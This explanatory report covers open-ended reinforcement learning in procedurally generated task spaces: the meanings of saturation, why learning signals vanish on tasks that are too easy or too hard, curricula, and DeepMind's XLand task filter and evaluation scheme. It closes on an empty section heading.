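# Open-ended learning in procedurally generated task spaces: do agents keep learning or saturate?

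## What is a procedurally generated task space, and what does it mean for learning to saturate?

Open-ended learning is an approach within reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from trial, error and reward. It aims to produce an agent that keeps gaining new abilities for as long as training runs. Such an agent needs far more practice problems than anyone could write by hand, so researchers write a program to generate them. The set of all problems this program could generate is a procedurally generated task space. Some of these spaces contain billions of problems, yet agents can still stop improving in them. This is usually called saturation, though papers use the term in more than one sense.

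### Reinforcement learning and generated tasks

A reinforcement learning agent takes actions one step at a time and receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens. Its *policy*, here always a neural network, is the rule it uses to choose actions. The *return* is the total reward from one attempt. Many systems discount it, so later rewards count for less. A *rollout* is the record of one attempt by the current policy. During training, the agent produces rollouts, and the training algorithm compares their returns and adjusts the network so that actions that led to high returns become more likely. The agent then repeats the process with the adjusted policy.

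A *task* is one complete problem, with a starting situation, a goal that gives reward, and any other players. Papers on games often call it a level. For example, *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (2022) describes a typical maze task. The maze is a grid of 16 by 16 cells, and the agent can observe only the 5 by 5 area around itself. It can turn or move forward, and it has 648 steps to reach the goal. If it reaches the goal, it earns 1 minus 0.9 times the fraction of the time limit used; otherwise it earns nothing. An agent that arrives after 162 steps, a quarter of the limit, therefore gets a return of 0.775.

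Procedural generation means making such tasks by running a program. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (Nugent and Deng, 2026) defines a procedural generator as a deterministic map from a list of parameters to a finished example. The paper's examples are rendered pictures with correct labels, but the definition also fits a program that turns numbers into mazes. The paper treats an ordinary dataset as a fixed number of queries already made to a generator. Training on a dataset eventually repeats examples, whereas a generator can supply a new one at every training step. The choice of example can also depend on how the learner is doing.

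Each added parameter multiplies the number of possible tasks. Suppose a maze generator takes four parameters: the side length (ten values), the share of cells that are walls (ten values), the corner that holds the goal (four values), and a random seed that determines where the walls go (a thousand values). That makes 400,000 parameter settings. Adding a fifth parameter, the number of locked doors (zero to four), brings the total to two million. The generator in *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* takes the walls themselves as input, one bit for each of 256 cells, so it accepts 2²⁵⁶ inputs, or about 10⁷⁷.

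Counts like these are a poor measure of variety, since many of those mazes differ only by a wall or two. They are also a poor measure of difficulty. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (2026) includes a maze-making guide that rates mazes up to 7 by 7 as easy and those larger than 10 by 10 as hard, and lists twists, dead ends and narrow corridors as other factors. A small change to one parameter can therefore make a trivial task hopeless for a given agent.

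### From single games to task spaces

For most of the 2010s, the famous results in reinforcement learning came from agents trained on a single game. AlphaZero beat world-champion programs at chess, shogi and Go, but it had to train separately for each game, as DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) notes. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) adds that such agents often cope with new maps and opponents if the goal is the same as in training, but can fail completely if the goal changes.

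Even a change that makes a game easier can hurt a trained agent's performance. In the Atari game Pong, the computer-controlled opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can learn to return the ball by tracking that paddle. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, built a version in which the opponent's paddle stays still whenever the ball is heading for the agent. They altered many other Atari games in similar ways, for instance by stopping all the traffic in a game about crossing a road. On 15 games with one alteration each, human players did better after the change on 13. The most robust of the standard deep-learning agents, which used an algorithm called IMPALA, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15. Each of these agents had practised on a single unaltered game, so the results don't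 show how an agent with more varied practice would have done.

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of varied practice directly. They built Procgen, a suite of 16 generators of game-like tasks, trained agents on sets of between 100 and 100,000 tasks, and then measured them on *held-out* tasks, which are kept back for testing. Agents with small training sets did well on the tasks they knew and much worse on new ones. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training tasks to close the gap. In a second experiment, the agents always met the same tasks in the same order and moved on only after a success. They became competent at the first several, but when Cobbe and colleagues shuffled the order at test time, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing of general use.

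Variety helps, but it has to be the right sort. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on Procgen's maze game, in which a mouse looks for cheese. The walls differed from maze to maze, but the cheese was always in the upper right corner. The agent became good at finding its way, but when they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. In another Procgen game, where a coin is normally at the far right end, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training tasks greatly reduced the same mistake. An agent learns to cope with whatever varies in its training, and if the goal never moves, going to the corner works as well as going to the cheese.

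This is the argument for generating goals as well as scenery. In DeepMind's XLand, for example, every task combines a 3D world, a goal for each player and a set of co-players. A larger space doesn't remove the problem, though. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) warns that an agent can overfit to the kinds of task the generator tends to make, even if it doesn't overfit to individual tasks.

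### What makes learning open-ended

A large supply of tasks does not guarantee continued learning. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes a "learning wall", the point at which training on a finite set of challenges has converged and more of the same training adds nothing. Open-ended learning aims to get past this wall by changing the tasks as the agent changes, so that the agent always has something left that it can learn.

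*Causality in the human niche* (2025) traces open-endedness to artificial life and evolutionary algorithms, where researchers hoped simulated evolution would keep producing new things, as natural evolution seems to. Developmental psychology contributed the zone of proximal development, Lev Vygotsky's name for the problems that a learner cannot yet solve alone but can solve with help. Many methods for choosing tasks aim for something like that zone.

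Much recent work uses the precise definition of open-endedness that Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) give in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They consider a system that produces a sequence of things, which they call artifacts, and an observer who studies these and tries to predict later ones. The system is open-ended for that observer if the sequence is both novel and learnable.

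Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artifact number T after studying the first t of them, and E for the average over chance. Novelty requires that for every t and every later T there is a still later T′ with

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words, if the observer stopped studying now, something harder to predict would always be on its way. Learnability requires that for every T, and whenever t < t′ < T,

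E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

That is, more study always makes a given artifact easier to predict.

Two imaginary televisions show why the definition needs both novelty and learnability. The first shows random static. Once an observer has learned the statistics of the static, nothing that follows is more surprising, so novelty fails. Someone keeps switching the second to random, unrelated channels. Each switch is a surprise, but watching the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one, so learnability fails. Hughes and colleagues suggest a research lab's papers, read by a student from another lab, as an example that meets both conditions. The later papers surprise the student more than the earlier ones, and reading the earlier ones helps the student understand the later ones.

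Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who observes it and for how long. A machine that designs aircraft could be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse that could learn nothing from the designs, or for an alien who knows so much about aerospace that it might find nothing new in them. When the artifacts are successive versions of an agent in training, the observer is a person trying to predict what the agent will be able to do next. Hughes and colleagues judge that AdA, a later DeepMind agent trained on an enlarged XLand, was open-ended in this sense for about a month before novelty began to level off. They attribute the leveling off to limits in the richness of the task space and the size of the agent's network.

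There are other definitions of open-endedness. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) lists an evolutionary one, based on diversity and growing complexity, and one that treats open-endedness as a search without a final goal, but adopts the definition by Hughes and colleagues. In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) raise a more serious objection, that an agent could produce new and learnable behaviours forever without getting better at anything. They propose measuring useful information instead, meaning the least information about the environment that an agent would need to reach a given level of expected reward. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep increasing that quantity in proportion to time.

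They work this out for bandits, problems where each attempt is a single choice with an uncertain payoff. With K choices, identifying the best one takes at most log K units of information, so no bandit with a finite list of choices is open-ended, however long the agent plays. Their open-ended example has an infinite list of items, each with an unknown value that is negative on average. The agent picks any finite bundle and receives the sum of the values, plus noise, so it can always do better by discovering more items with positive values. The objection seems right for anyone who wants to know whether agents keep learning, since the definition has to include performance. But the replacement so far covers only bandits, and it would be hard to compute for a maze, let alone for XLand.

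### Three meanings of saturation

An agent that has "saturated" may be in any of three conditions.

The first is a *vanishing learning signal*, in which attempts at the current training tasks give almost no useful update to the policy. In *ClawLoop* (2026), a system that generates practice tasks for a language-model agent, the usual training rule compares several attempts at the same task. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the comparison gives no useful update. Between a third and a half of the 1,024 tasks generated in each round were useless for this reason.

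A *performance plateau* occurs when an agent's score on a fixed set of tasks stops rising although training continues. It is the easiest of the three to observe, but observing it is not enough to identify its cause.

An *exhausted task space* no longer contains tasks that are both new to the agent and learnable by it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, train the task generator along with the agent because, they say, a fixed pool of tasks or an unchanging generator eventually becomes exhausted. They treat this more as a premise than as a measured result. Exhaustion is hard to measure because it is a claim about every task the generator could make. It also depends on the agent, since a space that is exhausted for a small network might still contain new tasks that a larger one can learn.

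Each condition can occur without the other two. For example, an agent might train on generated mazes and be tested weekly on the same hundred held-out mazes.

- One morning the generator happens to produce only tiny mazes, which the agent solves every time. The learning signal is gone until larger mazes arrive at noon. The weekly score still rises, and there are plenty of unseen mazes of a suitable size.
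- Some weeks later the agent solves all hundred test mazes. The score cannot go higher, so this is a plateau. In training, meanwhile, the agent is getting steadily better at larger mazes, every one of them new.
- Now suppose that the generator can make only twelve different mazes. The agent has tried them all by the end of the first day, so nothing new is left and the task space is exhausted. But it still fails each of them about half the time. It goes on learning from them, and for a while its test score goes on rising too.

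If the learning signal disappears permanently, scores must plateau, because a policy that receives no useful updates cannot improve. But scores can also plateau while the signal remains, either because the test has become too easy or because it requires something the training tasks never teach. The rest of this report uses a separate name for each condition.

Experiments with a current language model show that the training signal can decline while scores on held-out tests still rise. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A-RSI*, trained a model that reads images on a pool of 500 questions about charts and geometry. They use "saturation" to mean a declining training signal, not a plateau on held-out tests. Over three rounds of training, the number of questions that still gave a signal fell from 239 to 195, while the average score on eleven outside benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 58.8. The score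 stalled only when training continued on the original pool. It was 58.4 after six rounds, and in the next round so many questions gave no signal that the run broke down.

The task space still had unused questions. After the third round, a second copy of the model received 400 of them, drawn from a fixed library of question-writing programs, and it reached 60.4 after the same six rounds. Liu and colleagues ran each version only once. The new pool also included tables and counting problems that the old one lacked, so some of the gain may come from these new kinds of question.

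## Why does training stall on tasks that are too easy or too hard?

The learning signal vanishes when an agent always fails a task, because it never finds out what works, or always solves it, because it has nothing left to correct. Even a policy with a single parameter shows how severe the effect is.

### A policy with one parameter

Take a task that pays 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a policy that chooses once between a right action and a wrong one. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and picks the right action with probability

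p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)).

This S-shaped curve is a sigmoid. A very negative θ puts p near 0, and a large positive θ puts it near 1. Because success pays 1 and failure pays nothing, the expected reward equals p. Training moves θ in proportion to the slope of the expected reward, its gradient, which for a sigmoid is

dp/dθ = p(1−p).

The gradient is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, and about 0.001 when p is 0.001 or 0.999.

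REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, changes θ only after an attempt that earned reward, which happens with frequency p. Each success then moves θ by an amount proportional to 1−p, since the policy needs little change if success was already nearly certain. Updates are therefore large but very rare on a hard task, and frequent but tiny on an easy one.

The speed of learning suffers twice. θ moves at rate p(1−p), and each unit of movement in θ changes p by p(1−p) again. Under gradient flow, the idealised case of continuous, tiny steps, this gives

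dp/dt = p²(1−p)².

Integrating 1/(p²(1−p)²) gives the time needed to get from one success rate to another. Rising from 0.001 to 0.01 takes about 905 time units, from 0.01 to 0.1 about 95, and from 0.1 to 0.5 about 13. The length of a unit depends on the step size, so only the ratios matter. An agent that starts at 0.001 spends about nine tenths of the time it needs to reach 0.5 just getting to 0.01. The formula is symmetric, so going from 0.99 to 0.999 also takes about 905 units, even though it adds little reward and each attempt uses as much compute as any other.

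*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) derives the same p(1−p) factor for a slightly larger problem and compares it with supervised learning. There the factor is just 1−p, because a teacher supplies the right action and the learner doesn't have to find it by chance. In the one-parameter policy, supervised learning raises p from 0.001 to 0.01 in about 2.3 time units, compared with 905 without a teacher.

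### Comparing several attempts at one task

Many systems that train language models use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt by its reward minus its group's average reward. With two successes in eight attempts, the average is 0.25, so each success scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every score is zero. When each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of this is p⁸ + (1−p)⁸.

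| Success rate p | Gradient p(1−p) | Chance that 8 outcomes are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 99.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 92.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 43.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 43.0% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 92.3% |

The last two columns describe the same effect. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) gives the expected variance of the outcomes in a group of g attempts as p(1−p)(g−1)/g, which is the familiar p(1−p) with a small correction for group size. At the worst point of the training it describes, 85% of groups gave no gradient.

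On very hard tasks, even groups with mixed outcomes provide a poor training signal. At p = 0.01, about 97% of these groups contain exactly one success, so the update depends on that single attempt and is very noisy, as *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out. Larger groups help up to a point. With 16 attempts at p = 0.1, the chance that all fail drops to 18.5%, by the calculation in *I-SDPO* (2026), but at p = 0.01 it is still 85%.

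How many real problems sit at the two ends? Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, looked at this for Qwen3.5-9B, a language model, on a set of grade-school maths problems. In their sample of attempts, the model never solved 57.5% of the problems and always solved 22.5%. Its average success rate, 32.5%, looks healthy. If every problem had that success rate, 56% of pairs of attempts would have equal outcomes, but the real figure was 90%. (They used groups of only two for this measurement, so the model could probably solve some of the "never" problems occasionally.)

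Training the model with groups of four raised accuracy on test problems only from 25.5% to 28.4%, and 69% of the logged groups gave no gradient. With groups of eight, accuracy reached 81.7%. This gain is larger than the formula alone suggests, since for a problem with p = 0.1, the share of groups that give a gradient rises only from 34% to 57%. Early gains probably compound, because once the model stops failing a problem almost every time, that problem starts to give regular updates.

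Nie and colleagues also tried groups of four in which each success scored +1 and each failure −1, regardless of how the rest of the group did. This reached 73.8%. Groups that fail completely now have some effect, because training makes each failed answer less likely and shifts probability to other answers, including correct ones. But this only partly solves the problem. In the one-parameter policy, a failure with score −1 moves θ by only p, so θ barely changes when p = 0.001.

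GRPO usually also divides the scores by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which enlarges the updates when successes are rare. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that with very large groups this amounts to maximising 2 arcsin √p instead of p. The gradient of the one-parameter policy becomes √(p(1−p)), so at p = 0.01 it is about 0.1 instead of 0.01. With groups of eight, however, their formula limits the gain to a factor of about 2.6. Rejection sampling can draw answers until it finds a correct one and train on that. It maximises log p, which has the same favourable gradient as supervised learning, but at p = 0.001 it needs a thousand attempts per correct answer on average. Davis and Recht note that no method in this family makes progress if neither the model nor a person can produce a correct answer.

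### Vanishing gradients in large networks

A real network has far more than one parameter, and its rewards may take many values. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version of the result. For a given prompt, let V be the model's expected reward and STD the standard deviation of the rewards its answers earn. Then

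‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · STD^(2/3),

where L is the length of the answer and γ measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. If nearly all the likely answers earn the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, even if that reward is poor. For rewards of 0 and 1, STD is √(p(1−p)), which is small at both ends.

Training can stall even when the cause isn't poor exploration, meaning that the model hasn't yet sampled the good answers. Razin and colleagues showed this with small classification problems in which they could compute the exact gradient instead of estimating it from samples. They first trained networks to spread their guesses over a set of labels, and then, for some examples, rewarded only a label outside that set. Reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised learning got there quickly. For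 a simplified linear model, they also proved that the time needed grows at least as fast as 1/STD² with reinforcement learning, but only as log(1/STD) with supervised learning. The gap between 905 and 2.3 time units is an example of this difference.

On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the default training reached a reward of 0.10, and larger learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied output did not raise it. Adam, the standard optimiser, rescales the update for the whole batch, so prompts without a signal still contribute almost nothing compared with the others. Adding a phase of supervised training beforehand raised the reward to 0.54. When this phase used only 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the training steps, the model later reached 96% of the reward it got after the full phase. A few demonstrations can move p away from zero, and reinforcement learning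 can then improve it further.

### Why a vast task space does not help by itself

Suppose a generator makes mazes of sizes 1 to 100, all equally likely. An agent always solves mazes up to size 10, never solves those of size 15 or larger, and sometimes solves the four sizes in between. The agent learns only from those four sizes, which make up 4% of its training tasks. Extending the generator to size 200 reduces that share to 2%. Extra tasks help only if the agent sometimes solves them now or will reach them later.

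The band of useful difficulty also moves as the agent learns. Once the agent has mastered size 14, the useful mazes may be sizes 15 to 18, and a training set chosen for the earlier agent is worthless. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) trained language models on generated sorting problems. They found that a fixed range of easy problems eventually contained nothing useful, and that only a small share of a fixed wide range was useful at any point in training. In very large spaces, a random generator may also hardly ever produce a valid task to pick from. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this limitation in *No Regrets* for their own method, which picks tasks with high p(1−p).

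*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for language models trained by gradient flow, the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to v^(−1/3), where v is the variance of the reward at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. With rewards of 0 and 1, v is the average of p(1−p), where p is the success rate on a prompt. If p is one half on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest, v is a hundredth of what it would be if p were one half on every prompt, and the minimum time is about 4.6 times as long. Training can take much longer than this minimum.

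Tasks that are too easy matter more as training goes on. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) reports that as GRPO raises accuracy, most groups become almost entirely correct and their scores shrink towards zero, while the few remaining failures get large negative scores. An engineer may miss this because loss and accuracy curves can look stable while the updates lose their effect, according to *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026). The share of equal-outcome groups is a more direct measure. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that the share of problems on which every attempt failed correlated at −0.86 with model performance across training checkpoints. That doesn't establish a cause, since a weaker model will fail more problems completely whatever the reason for its weakness.

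### A curriculum with missing stages

If a hard task gives an agent no learning signal, the agent may need to train on easier tasks first. In *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Liu and David (2026) tested how many easier tasks are needed. Their agent drives a fire engine between opposite corners of an 8 by 8 grid while avoiding burning tiles. A search program generated five easier maps from a hard one, and Liu and David ordered all six by the share of direct routes that fire blocked. Agents trained for 50,000 steps on each map in their curriculum and were then tested on the sixth map.

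| Training maps | Total steps | Success on map 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 only | 300,000 | 0% |
| 5, 6 | 100,000 | 0% |
| 4, 5, 6 | 150,000 | 100% |
| 3 to 6 | 200,000 | 100% |
| 2 to 6 | 250,000 | 100% |
| 1 to 6 | 300,000 | 100% |

The agent that started on map 4 succeeded with half the steps of the agent that saw only map 6, so a shortage of practice doesn't explain why the map 6 agent failed. Exploration might explain part of it, because Liu and David reset the agent to fully random actions at the start of each map, and an agent with more maps therefore restarted exploration more often. The two-map agent also had fewer steps than any successful agent. A fixed policy may also repeat the same actions every time on a fixed map, so a score of 100% over 3,000 test episodes could reflect a single successful route.

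The choice of maps mattered more than their order. Liu and David trained 30 more agents on random sequences of six maps, and these succeeded 10% of the time with 10,000 steps per map and 63% with 100,000. Sorting the same maps from easy to hard made almost no difference. Liu and David estimated difficulty by counting routes, which was an imperfect measure. By this measure, map 3 was moderately difficult, but an agent trained on it alone earned no positive reward.

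This tests the p(1−p) formula only indirectly, because the agent used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action instead of following a policy gradient, and because it received small rewards and penalties along the way. These rewards and penalties may even have misled the agent on map 6, where its final average return of zero suggests that it had learned to stay out of the fire without ever reaching the goal.

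### Where the simple model breaks down

The one-parameter policy treats each task in isolation. In a real network, practice on one task changes the success rate on others, so p on a hard task can rise before the agent has earned any reward there. For example, when only the final answer counts, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves 59% of 5-step problems and under 1% of 45-step problems. If practice on short problems raises its per-step reliability to 98%, it solves 40% of 45-step problems.

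In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analyzed this process in a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They proved that if training problem lengths increase in moderate steps, each length starts to give a useful gradient before the gradient from the previous length runs out. If the gaps are large, long plateaus separate the stages. In a small experiment with lengths 5, 15 and 45, progress moved from each length to the next. With only lengths 5 and 35, success on the longer problems stayed near zero throughout.

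Huang and colleagues saw something similar when language models learned to multiply. A model with 1.5 billion parameters quickly passed 90% when trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers, but stayed at zero for 1,000 updates when trained only on five-digit ones. A model with 4 billion parameters could start learning on four-, five- or six-digit numbers, and its skill carried over to untrained lengths of up to nine digits. So even uniform sampling can produce a kind of curriculum, provided the space has no large gaps in difficulty. However, they varied only the length of problems, and easier tasks may not help with one that needs a quite different skill.

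Sharing a network between tasks can also harm learning. In an example from Schaul and colleagues, two tasks share one parameter, and improving on one lowers the success rate on the other. Once the agent has mastered the first task, it has to start the second from a very low success rate. About 20% of their training runs passed through an extremely flat plateau of this kind. These plateaus occur without any damage to the network's ability to learn, although such damage can also cause stalls.

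More detailed rewards can also give the agent something to learn from when all its attempts succeed or all fail. In the maze task described earlier, a faster route earns more, so eight successful attempts can still have different returns and teach the agent to hurry. This helps only when the task is easy, because every failed attempt at the maze earns zero. For hard tasks, designers can reward partial progress, but the agent may settle for the partial reward. Some methods also let the agent learn from groups of attempts with equal outcomes. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes one that uses the model's uncertainty about each word, and another in which a language model repairs failed attempts and the policy trains on the corrected versions.

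Exploration bonuses, which reward the agent for unfamiliar situations or varied behaviour, can provide a learning signal before the first success. How much they help depends on how many wrong options there are. Schaul and colleagues found that uniformly random exploration removed the plateaus in their example, where the agent had only two actions and a random choice was right half the time. Language models choose among far more possible answers, and a bonus for randomness didn't help them in the 2023 experiments by Razin and colleagues.

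## How did DeepMind's XLand try to keep its agents learning?

XLand is a space of multiplayer games set in simulated 3D worlds. Stooke and colleagues introduced it in July 2021, together with a training process meant to keep supplying an agent with tasks it could learn from. Plain reinforcement learning on a fixed distribution of XLand tasks had not succeeded, so they added three nested loops around it. The inner loop filters the tasks each agent trains on, the middle loop compares the agents in a population and adjusts their filters, and the outer loop replaces the whole population with a new generation.

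### Worlds, goals and co-players

The world in an XLand task is a walled area with floors at up to six heights, connected by ramps. It contains cubes, pyramids, spheres and slabs in three colours. These obey simulated physics, so a sphere may roll away before the agent finds it. Up to three players see the world from a first-person view and can pick things up. Each has a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or a player for three seconds before it reappears where it started.

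Goals use four relations: near, on, see and hold. Between them, the players, nine of the objects and five floor colours give 212 basic statements, such as "I am holding the purple sphere" or "the black cube is on the orange floor". Up to three statements or negated statements, joined by AND, make an option, and a goal joins up to three options with OR. A player's goal might be:

An agent's goal in XLand might be either to hold the purple sphere while near the black cube, or to have the yellow pyramid on the white floor while the opponent does not see the agent.

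An attempt lasts 900 steps, or two minutes in real time. A player earns a reward of 1 for every step on which its goal is satisfied, so its undiscounted return can range from 0 to 900. A player that takes 300 steps to satisfy its goal and then keeps it satisfied gets 600. The agent's policy receives its own goal as an input but not its reward or the other players' goals, so it has to work out from the image whether it has succeeded.

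Co-players can change what a task demands even if the world and the goals stay the same. Suppose an agent and its co-player both want to hold either a purple or a yellow sphere. If the co-player grabs the purple one and walks off, the agent should go for the yellow one. If the co-player uses its gadget on anyone it sees, the agent may first have to stay out of sight. Hide and seek needs only one statement per player, "I see the opponent" for the seeker and "the opponent does not see me" for the hider.

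Stooke and colleagues estimate that a world of 9 by 9 tiles can have more than 10¹⁶ layouts, counting only those whose ramps connect properly and where a player can move between any two points in an area covering at least half the world. They also estimate that there are more than 10³⁷ two-player games, given about 200 basic statements and goals made of three options with three statements each. This assumes that each statement can become true independently of the others, which can't be quite right, since a cube on the blue floor will rarely be on the white floor too. Many of the games are also near-duplicates. Swapping colours separately among the cubes, the pyramids and the spheres turns one game into as many as 216 versions that should be about equally hard.

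### Why smoothness matters for a curriculum

A curriculum needs intermediate steps, since large gaps in difficulty can stall learning. Stooke and colleagues therefore wanted a *smooth* task space, in which a small change to a task changes its difficulty only slightly.

They define the distance between two goals as the share of possible situations in which one goal gives a reward and the other doesn't. A situation here is a combination of true and false statements. They also define a goal's exploration difficulty, which for a single player is the share of situations that give no reward. Consider three goals built from three independent statements, which allow eight situations:

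| Goal | Rewarded situations | Exploration difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the purple sphere | 4 of 8 | 0.5 |
| Hold it AND be near the yellow cube | 2 of 8 | 0.75 |
| Hold it AND be near the cube AND see the opponent | 1 of 8 | 0.875 |

The distance between the first two goals is 0.25, and their difficulty also differs by 0.25. Stooke and colleagues prove that the difference in difficulty never exceeds the distance. A generator can therefore build a gradual sequence by adding one condition at a time.

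DeepMind's researchers applied up to 30 small changes to 9 by 9 layouts and measured how the lengths of the shortest routes changed. Small changes to the floor heights generally produced small changes in the routes. The researchers then used small changes to produce harder worlds. They started with an open room and repeatedly made slightly altered copies of the worlds in the training set, while training an agent whose only goal was to get near one particular object. The agent tried each copy 100 times. A copy joined the training set if the agent scored in at least one attempt but in fewer than half, and left the set once this was no longer true. Over time the worlds acquired long routes, forks and narrow paths. The main training process drew on this collection of worlds.

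Smoothness in this sense is only a rough guide to how hard a task is to learn. One hand-made puzzle asks the agent to put a black and a yellow cube near a purple cube, but not near each other. One of the eight true-or-false combinations of these three conditions gives a reward, but to achieve it the agent has to arrange the cubes in a line, and very few physical arrangements qualify. DeepMind notes in its summary of the project that small changes to a task sometimes make it much more or less challenging, because worlds, goals and co-players interact. The proof about goals doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't account for the world or the co-player's behaviour.

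### The task filter

Even in a smooth space, most tasks are too easy or too hard for a particular agent at a particular time. XLand's inner loop, which Stooke and colleagues call dynamic task generation, tests each candidate task before the agent trains on it. The agent makes ten attempts, and so does a control policy that acts at random. The task enters training only if it meets three criteria. Write R for the agent's return and C for the control policy's return. With the example thresholds that Stooke and colleagues give, the criteria are:

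- The agent has not already mastered the task: P(R > 450) < 0.1.
- The agent reliably does better than random: P(R > C + 2) > 0.9.
- Acting at random is not enough: the average of C is below 5.

With ten attempts, each estimated probability is a multiple of 0.1. In all ten attempts, the agent must therefore stay at or below 450 and beat the control policy by more than 2. Here is how three invented tasks would fare.

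| Task | Agent's ten returns | Average at random | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the yellow sphere on a high ledge guarded by a co-player | 0 eight times, then 12 and 30 | 0 | Too hard: better than random in only 2 attempts |
| Be near the purple cube in a small open room | 700 to 860 | 3 | Too easy: above 450 in all 10 attempts |
| Put the black cube near the yellow pyramid, which is behind a wall | 40 to 310 | 0 | Accepted |

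The condition on random play removes goals that are often met by accident. For example, a player who has to stay out of an opponent's view may collect hundreds of points while wandering aimlessly. Comparing the agent with a control policy also guards against training on tasks where its actions don't affect the return. Stooke and colleagues mention that an earlier version of the agent could serve as the control policy, though they didn't use this method. The comparison would then show whether the agent had recently got better or worse at the task.

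These example thresholds accept tasks where the agent always gets some reward but never a great deal. They reject tasks that it solves half the time, where p(1−p) is highest. A task on which the agent scored 300 in five attempts and nothing in the other five would fail the test. The agent can still learn plenty from the accepted tasks because XLand's returns are graded. If it moves the cube in 400 steps instead of 700, it earns 300 more.

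The initial settings listed for the actual training runs were much looser. A task passed if the agent beat the control policy by the required margin in at least one of ten attempts and scored 375 or less at least once. The guarded sphere in the table would probably have passed both tests, while the cube in the open room would still have failed. The same filter can favour tasks with rare successes or tasks with reliable but modest scores, depending on its thresholds.

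Ten attempts is a small sample, so the strict version of the filter will reject many suitable tasks. An agent with a 95% chance of beating the control policy by the margin will do so ten times in a row only about 60% of the time. This matters little in a space as large as XLand, as long as the generator can quickly produce other suitable tasks.

A more serious problem is that fixed thresholds for "too hard" and "too easy" that help early on can make learning stall later, as Stooke and colleagues warn. For example, a filter with a limit of 450 discards a simple task when the agent scores 460, even if a score of 850 is possible and the agent still has a lot to learn. The filter can also keep accepting a task that the agent already plays perfectly, if the objects are so far away that nobody could score more than 400. As the agent improves, both kinds of mistake may affect more of its training.

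### A yardstick that moves

To adjust the thresholds, the system has to compare how well agents perform. Average return is a poor measure because a few tasks with high possible scores would dominate it, and because it can hide complete failure on a small part of the task space. The worst score over all tasks is also a poor measure, because every agent gets zero if even one task is impossible.

Stooke and colleagues therefore divide an agent's score on each goal by the best score that the agents trained so far can guarantee. They get this score from a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. The equilibrium is usually a mixture of agents, each chosen with a certain probability. XLand's versions of rock-paper-scissors, played with coloured spheres, show why a mixture is needed. An agent that always grabs the yellow sphere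 loses to anyone who holds the colour that beats yellow. Choosing at random among three agents avoids this weakness.

Stooke and colleagues summarise the resulting distribution of scores across goals by its percentiles from 0 to 50. If an agent's score at the 10th percentile is 0.8, it reaches at least 80% of the reference score on about nine tenths of the goals. One agent counts as better than another only if it scores at least as high at every one of these percentiles and higher at one or more. Stopping at the 50th percentile, the median, keeps narrow experts from looking good, because an agent that excels at 40% of the goals and gets nothing on the rest scores zero at all 51 percentiles.

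The reference score depends on which agents exist. Suppose the best known mixture of agents can guarantee 400 on some goal and an agent gets 300, so its score is 0.75. When a later agent raises the guarantee to 600, the old agent's score drops to 0.5 even though its behaviour hasn't changed. Agents would eventually have nothing left to gain against a fixed reference, but XLand's rises whenever an agent beats it.

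However, the reference stays where it was if a new generation is no better than the last. It also doesn't directly affect how a network learns, because reinforcement learning still maximises each agent's ordinary return on its training tasks. The percentiles only help to decide which agents the system copies. To compare generations when reporting results, Stooke and colleagues used a separate test set with a fixed group of co-players and fixed reference scores. Scores on this set can exceed 100%.

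### Population based training

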